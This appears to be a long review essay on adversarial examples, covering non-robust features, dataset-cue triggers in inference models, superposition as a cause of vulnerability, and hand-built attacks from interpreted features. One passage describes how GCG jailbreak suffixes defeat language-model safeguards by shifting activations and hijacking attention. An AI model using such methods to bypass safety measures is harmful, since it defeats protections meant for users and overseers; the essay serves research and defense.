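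*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) raised the most substantial objection. Nakkiran changed the PGD objective so that each altered picture had to fool one network while ten similar networks, trained from different random starting weights, still classified it correctly. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but they produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment using these attacks as training data, the new network scored 2.5% on the original test, compared with 23.7% using ordinary PGD under the same limit.

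Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a classifier vulnerable, using a data set with no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each picture is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand very large changes to the pixels. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a tiny change, while one stopped after a single pass through the data was robust.

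Engstrom and colleagues agreed that adversarial inputs can be bugs, and said they had never meant to deny this or to claim that the data is the only cause. They claimed that repairing the bugs will not be enough, because standard attacks also reverse features that help with ordinary images. The relabelling experiment supports this narrower claim well, because a network trained on the attacked images learned something about real photographs. It would have learned nothing about them if the attacks had exploited only random blind spots.

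The formal definition of a non-robust feature is weaker than the experiments. Goh pointed out in the comment on trucks and frogs that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one would produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because under it every data set has non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the definition allows Goh's mixtures but argued that the fixed-rule experiment rules them out as an explanation, because an attack on a mixture would change only its useless part. The useful part would still indicate the old class, so a network trained on the attacked images would fail on the test set.

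### Features, bugs and shortcuts

Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a standard attack exploits each kind of weakness. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting weights and measured how much each successful attack on the original changed the copies' average output. A score near 0 means this output barely changed, so the attack exploited a weakness specific to the original network. A score of 1 means it changed as much as it would between real pictures of the two classes.

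When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. With a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. So some weak attacks exploit something that separately trained networks share and others don't, while stronger attacks almost always do.

In a second check, with similar results, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for images made by Nakkiran's method, most of which went back to the correct label. Both checks depend on networks of one design trained on the same data, so they may count a weakness common to that design as a feature of the data.

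Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features should be called useful at all. They argue that a useful feature should help under different training methods, including those that use no labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, and trained networks on them in several ways. Each figure below is the resulting accuracy divided by the accuracy from training on the original photographs.

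| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning (matching altered versions of the same picture) | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion (removing noise from pictures) | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. But they extracted the features from networks that had learned from labels, which may favour that method. In any case, the classifiers under attack normally do learn from labels, and for them the shortcuts predict the right answer. The finding matters more as evidence that non-robust features do not capture what a cat or a deer is.

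Non-robust features can also mislead a classifier when nobody is attacking it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140, or 4.28%. Removing the finest detail from those 2,140 photographs let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. Almost any change would produce some recovery, because the ordinary network had misclassified all of these photographs to begin with. The fine detail seems to mislead the network only in its original photograph. When Zhang and colleagues moved it into other photographs, the network gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

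These accounts explain adversarial examples mainly by the data and training, whereas *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that they come from overlap between features inside the network.

### Counting words

In text, researchers can often find what an attack exploits by counting words. Wallace and colleagues did this for their triggers against inference classifiers trained on SNLI, a large collection of labelled premises and hypotheses. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and when they needed to contradict a picture caption, they tended to write something easy, such as that nobody is there or that the people are asleep. Words like these become dataset cues, which are readable words that tend to appear with a label in the training data but don't determine it.

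Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word goes with a label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) · *p*(label) ) ]

The top of the fraction is the share of hypotheses that have both the word and the label. The bottom is the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. PMI is therefore 0 when there is no link, positive when the word and the label occur together more often than expected by chance, and negative when they occur together less often.

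The table uses invented counts for a collection with 10,000 hypotheses under each label. Because the labels are equally common, the fraction is three times the share of the word's uses that fall under the label. For "nobody" and contradiction, it is 3 × 290/300, or 2.9, and the natural logarithm of 2.9 is 1.06.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 100 to each count |
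|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| nobody | 2 | 8 | 290 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| zeppelin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

The last column shows why the raw score needs a correction. "Zeppelin" occurs only once, in a contradiction, so it gets the highest possible PMI. Wallace and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to every count, which pulls the scores of rare words towards 0 and has much less effect on common ones.

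They ranked all the words in the SNLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then checked where the words found by their gradient search ranked. "Nobody", which causes 99.43% of entailment pairs to be classified as "contradiction", has the highest PMI with that label of any word in the data. All ten trigger words listed for "contradiction" are above the 97th percentile, including "sleeping", "cats", "aliens" and "zombies". Eight of the ten for "neutral" are above the 98th percentile, including "winning", "vacation" and "joyously".

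The search used only the classifiers' gradients, not these counts, yet it found words that a person could have picked out from the counts alone. Words taken from the top of the ranking also work as triggers, without any gradient search. The classifiers had therefore learned the cues, and the triggers exploit them.

The match is not perfect. "Adoptive" pushes the classifier towards "neutral" although it is only at the 27th percentile for that label. Perhaps the classifier treats it like other family words, such as "siblings" and "brothers", which rank very high. PMI cannot capture this similarity because it scores each word separately.

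### Why triggers rarely produce "entailment"

Triggers easily move a classifier's answer away from "entailment", but they rarely change another answer to "entailment". Wallace and colleagues tested single-word triggers on contradiction pairs, 84.80% of which the classifier had labelled correctly. With their five best words, its accuracy was still between 63.79% and 70.93%. The answers that changed mostly became "neutral". Putting "joyously" in front of the hypothesis raised the share of "neutral" answers from 10.10% to 29.04% and lowered the share of "entailment" answers from 5.10% to 0.03%.

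Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on a different kind of cue for entailment, which is how much the hypothesis's wording overlaps with the premise's. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing", every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so "entailment" is a good guess. A trigger has to be the same word for every pair, so it can't be chosen to match each premise, and adding it usually reduces the overlap. Putting "joyously" in front of this hypothesis reduces the overlap from four out of four words to four out of five.

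The PMI rankings fit this explanation. Of the ten words the search found for "entailment", only five are above the 95th percentile, and "conspicuous" is at the 22nd. The search seems to have found few good single-word cues for that label because the classifiers mostly use something else. Wallace and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the overlap directly.

### When the cue is a pattern

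Single words explain much less of a trigger's effect in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues made triggers by surrounding a false answer, such as "new york", with other words, and put them in front of the paragraph. One of these triggers made the model answer "new york" to 42.9% of all "where" questions.

Some of the surrounding words are clear cues. For "why" questions, the search chose "because", the word with the highest PMI just before their real answers. PMI does not explain other choices. The search put "how" into a trigger for "who" questions, although "how" never occurs in the data within four words before the answer to one. Triggers that Wallace and colleagues assembled at random from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than the false answer alone.

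Word order, which PMI ignores, accounts for some of the difference. Shuffling the words around "new york" reduced the success rate from 42.9% to an average of 34.8%. The model also tends to choose any phrase of the right type, a weakness that a person can describe in a sentence but would not find in a list of word counts. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "where?", "when?" and "who?", and 96.0% of the time for "why?".

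Dataset cues in text differ from non-robust features in images, though both predict the label in the training data. Non-robust features are typically imperceptible, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes them as generally unrecognisable to people and noise-like when isolated. A dataset cue is an ordinary word that anyone can read, count and type. Dataset builders could weaken a cue such as "nobody" by collecting more entailed sentences that contain it, but they could not do this for a pattern they cannot see.

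Unlike an imperceptible change to an image, a cue word can also change the true label. Some of the answers that "nobody" produces may therefore be correct, and the PMI ranking cannot separate those pairs from the rest.

### Unreadable strings inside language models

The strings that GCG finds for large language models are visible and don't read as ordinary words. Apart from a few fragments related to the target, such a string is usually a sequence of tokens that nobody has written before, so there are no counts to look up. Recent studies have instead examined how adding such a string changes the model's activations.

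To describe a change in activations in words, researchers need directions with known meanings. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) produced 1,036 such directions, each for a pair of opposites such as formality and casualness. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, keeping matching stories as similar as possible in every other way. The researchers ran the stories through the model under study, averaged its activations for each side, and subtracted one average from the other. If a layer had three neurons, and the formal stories averaged (2, 1, 0) and the casual ones (1, 1, 1), the direction would be (1, 0, −1). A new text counts as formal to the extent that its activations point in that direction.

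The directions are stable. Two versions of the same direction, each computed from half of the stories, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994, where 1 means an identical direction. With only eight stories per side, the similarity was between 0.39 and 0.47. In each of three model families, all 1,036 directions also picked out at least one passage of real conversation or web text in which a second model confirmed the concept. Adding a direction to a model's activations usually moved its writing towards the concept.

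Scherbakov and colleagues then examined models under GCG attacks on their safeguards. The attack strings shifted the models' activations along directions related to safety. Pushing the activations back suppressed the harmful answers without making the models refuse more harmless requests. Reversing the shift would have made no difference if it had merely accompanied the attack.

Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that GCG strings receive an unusually large share of attention, while the rest of the prompt loses influence.

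These findings make a string's effect easier to understand than the string itself. Researchers can now name some of the concepts along which the activations move and show that the movement matters. But the measured shifts are averages over groups of prompts, so they describe what the attacks have in common and may miss what is peculiar to any one string. They also cover only a list of concepts that Scherbakov and colleagues chose for their relevance to safety. If a string worked partly through its spelling or punctuation, the list might well omit the relevant property.

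The effect of "nobody" can be traced from the training data to the wrong answer. The word occurs mostly in contradictions, the classifier learned that, and anyone who knows this can write a new sentence that has the same effect. For a GCG string, the known part of the explanation starts inside the model. Someone who knows that the string moves the activations along a certain direction can't infer from that why those particular tokens do it, or which other tokens would.

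## Can overlap between features explain attacks, and can it be exploited by hand?

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has neurons, but the features interfere with each other. When one is active, others with overlapping directions seem slightly active too. These false signals are usually small, but an attacker might be able to combine enough of them to change the model's answer. If so, overlap would explain at least some of the attacks that gradient searches find, and a person who had mapped the directions could build an attack without gradients.

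### Reading a feature back

Suppose feature *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, scaled to a length of 1. The layer's activations *h* are the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. A later layer can read feature *j* by taking the dot product of *h* with *v*ⱼ:

*v*ⱼ · *h* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ), summed over every other feature *i*

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference, in which each other feature's activation is weighted by the overlap between its direction and *v*ⱼ. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than *n* features, some must overlap.

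For example, a classifier might store four classes in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Each input has four entries, one per class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest entry.

| Input | Activations *h* | Logits for classes 1 to 4 | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) | (1, 0.1) | 1, 0.1, −1, −0.1 | 1 | 1 |
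| (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.3, 0.5, −0.3, −0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The two inputs differ only in their last two entries, which belong to classes 3 and 4. Class 3 points opposite to class 1, so raising its entry to 0.7 reduces the logit for class 1 to 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.3. Class 4 points opposite to class 2, so lowering its entry from 0.4 to 0 raises the logit for class 2 from 0.1 to 0.5. The model now predicts class 2, although the first entry is still the largest.

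Training can produce this arrangement because most features are inactive on most inputs. The four-class model is always right when only one entry is active, and it makes mistakes only on certain combinations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks trained on such data represent more features than they have dimensions, and that they learn to cut off small activations, which removes much of the interference. The attacks in that study exploited the interference that remained. As superposition increased, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks is caused by superposition.

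Interference may also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that treating interference as noise to be minimised and filtered out is incomplete when features are correlated, as they are in real text.

### The best perturbation

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the most effective attack on a network like the four-class example. The network multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W* to get the activations *h*. It then computes the logit for each class *c* as *w*꜀ · *h*, where *w*꜀ is that class's readout direction.

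To move the answer from class *j* to class *k*, an attacker has to raise the logit for *k* relative to the logit for *j*. Adding a perturbation δ to the input adds *W*δ to the activations, so the difference between the two logits grows by

(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · *W*δ = δ · *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ). The attacker should therefore change each input entry in proportion to the overlap between that entry's direction and *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ.

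In the four-class example, an attack from class 1 to class 2 has *w*₂ − *w*₁ = (−1, 1). The four directions have overlaps of −1, 1, 1 and −1 with this vector, so the best attack lowers entries 1 and 4 and raises entries 2 and 3, all by the same amount. Changing each entry of the original input by 0.23 gives (0.77, 0.73, 0.23, 0.17). The activations are then (0.54, 0.56), and the model outputs class 2, though the correct class is still 1. The change has length 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the attack in the table.

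A classifier with a separate dimension for each class would use the four entries directly and classify this input correctly. An attacker could make it output 2 only by raising the second entry above the first, which would make 2 the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues tested these predictions on trained networks. As in the example, the correct answer was the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate it after every attack. They discarded any attack that changed the correct answer.

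The perturbations found by PGD closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions scored 0. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network *W*ᵀ(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two logits, so a gradient-based attack could hardly have found anything much different. In the 90-class network, two attacks without access to gradients matched the formula less closely. One that estimated the gradient from the network's outputs scored 0.79, and one that searched at random scored 0.55.

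Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial inputs. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's entries. In these small networks, overlap seems to cause the vulnerability.

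### Why an attack might transfer

The formula also predicts when an attack on one network will work on another. This transfer depends on both how many features share the space and which directions overlap. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). Class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71) in the first network and (0.71, −0.71) in the second. The direction from class 1 to class 2 is (−1, 1), and its overlap with class 3 is 0 in the first network and −1.41 in the second. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 therefore leaves the third entry unchanged in the first network, but lowers it more than any other entry in the second.

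Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap, so the best attack stays the same. Two separately trained networks should therefore share attacks if training gives them the same arrangement of directions, even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other.

Correlations in the data can have this effect, because training tends to keep features that are often active together from interfering with each other. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data, then tested each network's attacks on the others.

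| Correlations in the training data | Resulting arrangement | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies from network to network | 5% |
| Classes active in pairs | Each pair perpendicular, the rest free | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring often active together | Same order around the ring every time | 98% |

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. The overlap explanation adds a mechanism, in which the data also determines how the features overlap.

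However, networks can be vulnerable to the same attacks even if their features are arranged differently. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that compute the same function from different internal representations. One network's representation may be a stretched version of the other's, with different overlaps, as long as its final layer compensates for the stretching. Every attack on the input then works equally well on both networks, because their outputs are always the same. The formula gives the same result because the best attack depends only on the combination of *W* and the reading directions.

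Attacks on the activations themselves usually don't transfer between networks whose representations are random rotations of each other. A change to the activations that harms the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it, and with many dimensions the effect is usually close to zero. Gupta and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks on the pixels transferred well, but attacks on the activations rarely did, apart from some in the first layer. Someone who maps the directions in one network therefore cannot expect the map to hold for another, but an image built from that map might still fool both.

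### Overlap in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from them. They trained the transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final classification. A bottleneck with fewer than ten dimensions forces the class directions to overlap.

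They then compared two sets of values for each successful attack. The first measures how much each class direction overlaps with the difference between the target and source directions. The second estimates how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's logit. If overlap shapes the attack, the two sets should correlate even for classes other than the source and target. For instance, one attack that turned a truck into a car also suppressed "horse" and strengthened "ship". The correlations below exclude the source and target classes, which would match automatically. All the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2/255.

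| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the theory predicts. The two-dimensional transformer classifies poorly even without an attack, but a ResNet-50, a different kind of network, showed the same trend while staying at least 94.5% accurate on unaltered photographs.

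The last column is harder to reconcile with overlap as the main cause. With ten dimensions, the directions barely overlap and the correlation has almost gone, yet the attack succeeds nearly as often. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on blurred or noisy photographs rises with the width of the bottleneck, but accuracy under attack does not, and conclude that the vulnerability is not just due to too little capacity. But the same figures show that widening this layer does not protect the classifier. The attacks may exploit overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, or something else.

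Pretraining also weakens the explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange their classes in similar ways, with "cat" near "dog". When Stevinson and colleagues started instead from a transformer pretrained on millions of other photographs, the classes were evenly spaced and their order differed between runs. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes a network confuses, and the pretrained transformer made almost no mistakes.

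Bottlenecks can also arise unintentionally. A standard ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, so some of its class directions must overlap. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, can have a similar effect. In a transformer with no added bottleneck, stronger weight decay cut the number of dimensions it effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

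Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial inputs, but not that it is necessary. They expect its importance to vary between networks and attacks.

### Does robustness reduce overlap?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis propose that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial inputs. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable to attack.

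The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Activating a feature's opposite can only lower that feature's readout, and these networks set negative readouts to zero. Activating the opposite of an inactive feature therefore creates no false signal, which may explain the dip.

They also tested the effect in the other direction and found that adversarial training, which made the networks more robust, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

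In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the adversarial training experiment and found that the robust networks had dropped some features altogether. To see which ones, Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time. The set-up made this likely, because the attack could easily overwhelm the weak features, which never exceed 0.2. In a typical input, the strong features have a combined length of about 13, and the attack could change the input by about a tenth of its length, or 1.3.

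The evidence from real networks is indirect because nobody can count their true features. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Heavily overlapping features should be harder to separate, so they interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. They also found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

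The difference in reconstruction is similar but smaller in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained one version of GPT-2 Small further with attacks on its token embeddings and another without them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 1.129 for the version trained with attacks (the robust version) and 1.160 for the ordinary one. The robust version also had 26% fewer active features on a task of working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

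Lower reconstruction error could result from less overlap or from activations varying along fewer directions, which should also make them easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an explanation besides less overlap, but Elimadi found that adversarial training concentrated GPT-2's activations in fewer directions.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) contradicts the idea that robustness always requires less superposition. It uses sparse autoencoders to estimate a different quantity, the number of features a layer effectively uses. The count is ten if ten features share the total activation equally, and close to one if one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Adversarial training raised this count by up to a factor of two in networks trained to separate two classes, but cut it by up to 60% in networks trained to separate ten. In a ResNet-18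 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the count in the deepest layers grew up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with capacity to spare can become robust by adding features.

Their count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and does not measure which features overlap. A robust network might therefore hold more features in a safer arrangement. This is speculation, though it would fit the finding that the pattern of overlaps matters. A direct test would change only the overlap in a real network, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they cannot do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks remains unresolved.

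### A digit drawn by hand

Even if overlap explains only some attacks, a person may be able to exploit it by hand. Wilkinson and Anley did this with their toy digit classifier, though their draft is undated and preliminary.

The classifier computes 128 features directly from the pixels and then splits into two branches. The first branch applies a final layer to those features to classify the digit. The second compresses the features into two numbers, expands them back to 128 and applies the same final layer. Compression does little harm on ordinary digits, lowering accuracy from 95.81% to 94.34%. Because the branches share their features and final layer, any large difference between their answers must come from the compression.

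Nearly 40 of the features were in use, and Wilkinson and Anley plotted the directions of these features in the two-dimensional space. The features for 5 lay between those for 0 and those for 3, so adding a direction for 0 to a direction for 3 should produce a vector that points towards 5.

With made-up angles, let 0 point at 0°, 5 at 40° and 3 at 80°. If one feature for 0 and one for 3 are fully active and no feature for 5 is, the readout formula gives:

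- for 0: 1 + cos 80° = 1.17
- for 5: 0 + cos 40° + cos 40° = 1.53
- for 3: 1 + cos 80° = 1.17

The interference alone makes 5 the strongest.

The same effect explains why the squeezed branch classified the sum of the pictures for 0 and 3 as a 5. Wilkinson and Anley then drew a combination of a 3 and a 0 by eye, using only pure black and white pixels. The drawing activated one feature for 0, two for 3, and no others. After the squeezing, four features for 5 became active, and the branch classified the drawing as a 5. The other branch favoured 3.

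Wilkinson and Anley designed this drawing without gradients, using the plot and pictures of what each feature detects, so it is a feature-derived attack. They expect such attacks to survive changes in lighting or camera angle better than fine noise, because ordinary feature detectors respond to them, but they did not test this.

It is less clear that the drawing is an adversarial input, since that depends on its true label. A careful person might call it a 3, a 0, a 3 drawn over a 0, or no digit at all. The answer 5 is wrong in all of these cases, but in the last two the classifier had no correct answer to choose, because it must pick a single digit. Wilkinson and Anley did not ask anyone what digit they saw. The first branch's answer doesn't establish the true label either, since it is only another model's output.

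The experiment therefore shows that a person can use overlap to predict and control a classifier's output. It is weaker evidence that the method can make a classifier misclassify something people read easily. A drawing that most people read as a 3 but the squeezed branch classified as a 5 would be better evidence.

### Would it work on a larger model?

This attack is unusually easy in two dimensions because the ten digits have to share the directions around a circle, so another digit often lies between any two. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sum of two directions usually lies closest to those two, so an attacker would probably need to combine more features.

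Wilkinson and Anley list four conditions for the attack to work elsewhere. The model must use superposition, and the overlaps must be large enough for a manageable number of features to add up to a false signal. The attacker must have a map of the features, which sparse autoencoders can partly provide, and must be able to activate the chosen features in the same layer from a single input. This last condition is especially hard to meet in language models, where the features may start out at different words and attention has to bring them together. Wilkinson and Anley examined how large the overlaps might be but did not try the attack on a large model.

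They first trained toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions. For each feature, they found the other feature that overlapped with it most and measured how far the pair was from perpendicular. The average angle fell to about 8° as the networks grew, then rose to about 12°, a rise they could not explain. An angle of 12° corresponds to an overlap of 0.21. Even if several features overlapped with a target feature by that much, an attacker would need five of them at full strength to imitate it.

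They then measured the overlaps between the roughly 65,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2. On average, a feature's largest overlap with another was 0.49, and its 27th largest was 0.25. Since 4 × 0.25 = 1, they estimate that any four of the 27 features that overlap most with a target feature could together imitate it.

That estimate assumes that all four features are fully active and that nothing else cancels their effect. The overlaps are too large to come from packing unrelated features at random. Gemma 2's layers have more than 2,000 dimensions, and even with only 2,000, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02. The largest of 65,000 such overlaps would be only about 0.1. Many of the features that overlap most are therefore probably related in meaning, or are versions of one feature that the autoencoder has split. Wilkinson and Anley say further work is needed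 to separate related features from unrelated ones. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) argues that features with distant meanings can also interfere in language models.

The attack depends on this difference because the features it combines are supposed to look unrelated to the target. If the features that overlap most with "dog" are "puppy", "kennel" and "lead", a text that activates them will probably be about dogs, and a careful reader would classify it the same way as the model.

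## How are attacks on image classifiers built from interpreted features?

The hand-drawn digit worked by combining several features whose directions overlapped with the target. A copy-paste attack is simpler and needs only one feature, provided it responds to two things a person would never confuse. If the feature that detects a shark's teeth also responds to the stitching on a baseball, an attacker can paste a photograph of a baseball into a photograph of a whale and check whether the classifier labels the result "shark". The pasting is easy, but the attacker first has to find a suitable feature among the hundreds in each layer.

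### A map of what a network responds to

The baseball example is real and comes from *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), a study of InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The network applies the same neurons to every patch of a photograph, so each patch has its own list of activations. Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network and kept the list for one random patch of each. They arranged the lists on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell.

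Each average is a list of several hundred numbers, which a person can't readily interpret, so they turned each one into a picture. They started from an image and used gradients to adjust it until its activations pointed in the same direction as the average. The pictures show things like fur, water, text and fruit. To estimate how much each cell contributes to each class's logit, they multiplied every activation by the gradient of that logit with respect to the activation, and added up the products.

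They then looked for attacks by comparing two similar classes. One of the pictures that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball". The larger patch is too big to be adversarial because "baseball" is a defensible label for that picture, whereas a careful person would still label the picture with the small baseball "grey whale".

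Two other comparisons gave similar attacks. The network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank with its detectors for steam locomotives, which suggested that a patch showing a steam locomotive could change "snorkel" to "scuba diver". Adding noodles made the network favour "wok" over "frying pan", probably because the training data showed noodles with woks more often than with frying pans. That makes noodles a dataset cue, like the word "nobody" in the inference data.

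These pictures are selected examples, but Carter and colleagues also measured success rates. For each comparison between classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 photographs, or about 1 in 2 if the attacker could choose the best corner and size for each photograph. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the attacks did not work just by covering up the original object. They tested only one network, and some comparisons produced no patch. They say that patches designed pixel by pixel with a gradient search are far more effective.

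Carter and colleagues used gradients to make the map but not to alter the photographs they attacked. The baseball attack was therefore derived from features, although a person had to notice the stitching in the map.

### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas's program, which found the "nobody" neuron, describes neurons without anyone having to interpret a picture. For images, they applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, such as corridors and swimming holes. The program used photographs in which people had labelled individual pixels. The labels cover 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

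The program first converts each neuron's activations into yes-or-no values. It sets a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all pixels, and counts the neuron as active at those pixels alone. It then scores a candidate description by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the description is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

The score is 1 if the two sets of pixels are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. The program scores each concept on its own, then uses beam search to build longer formulas with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten best formulas at each step. Mu and Andreas usually limited formulas to ten concepts.

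One real description is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The table shows how the search could find it, using invented counts for a neuron active at 50 of 10,000 pixels.

| Description | Pixels where it is true | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 100 | 30 | 30 / (50 + 100 − 30) = 0.25 |
| water OR river | 120 | 40 | 40 / (50 + 120 − 40) = 0.31 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 60 | 38 | 38 / (50 + 60 − 38) = 0.53 |

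Excluding blue loses two of the active pixels but removes 58 inactive ones, so the score rises.

Real scores are much lower, averaging 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The threshold is partly responsible, because a neuron active at 0.5% of pixels cannot score above 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every active pixel falls inside the concept. Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields.

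Mu and Andreas judged 69% of the neurons they inspected by hand to be meaningful and the other 31% to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. Even a meaningful neuron can have a confusing formula. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, which had no label in the collection. For 28 of the 88 meaningful neurons, a person had to look at the pictures to see what the listed things had in common.

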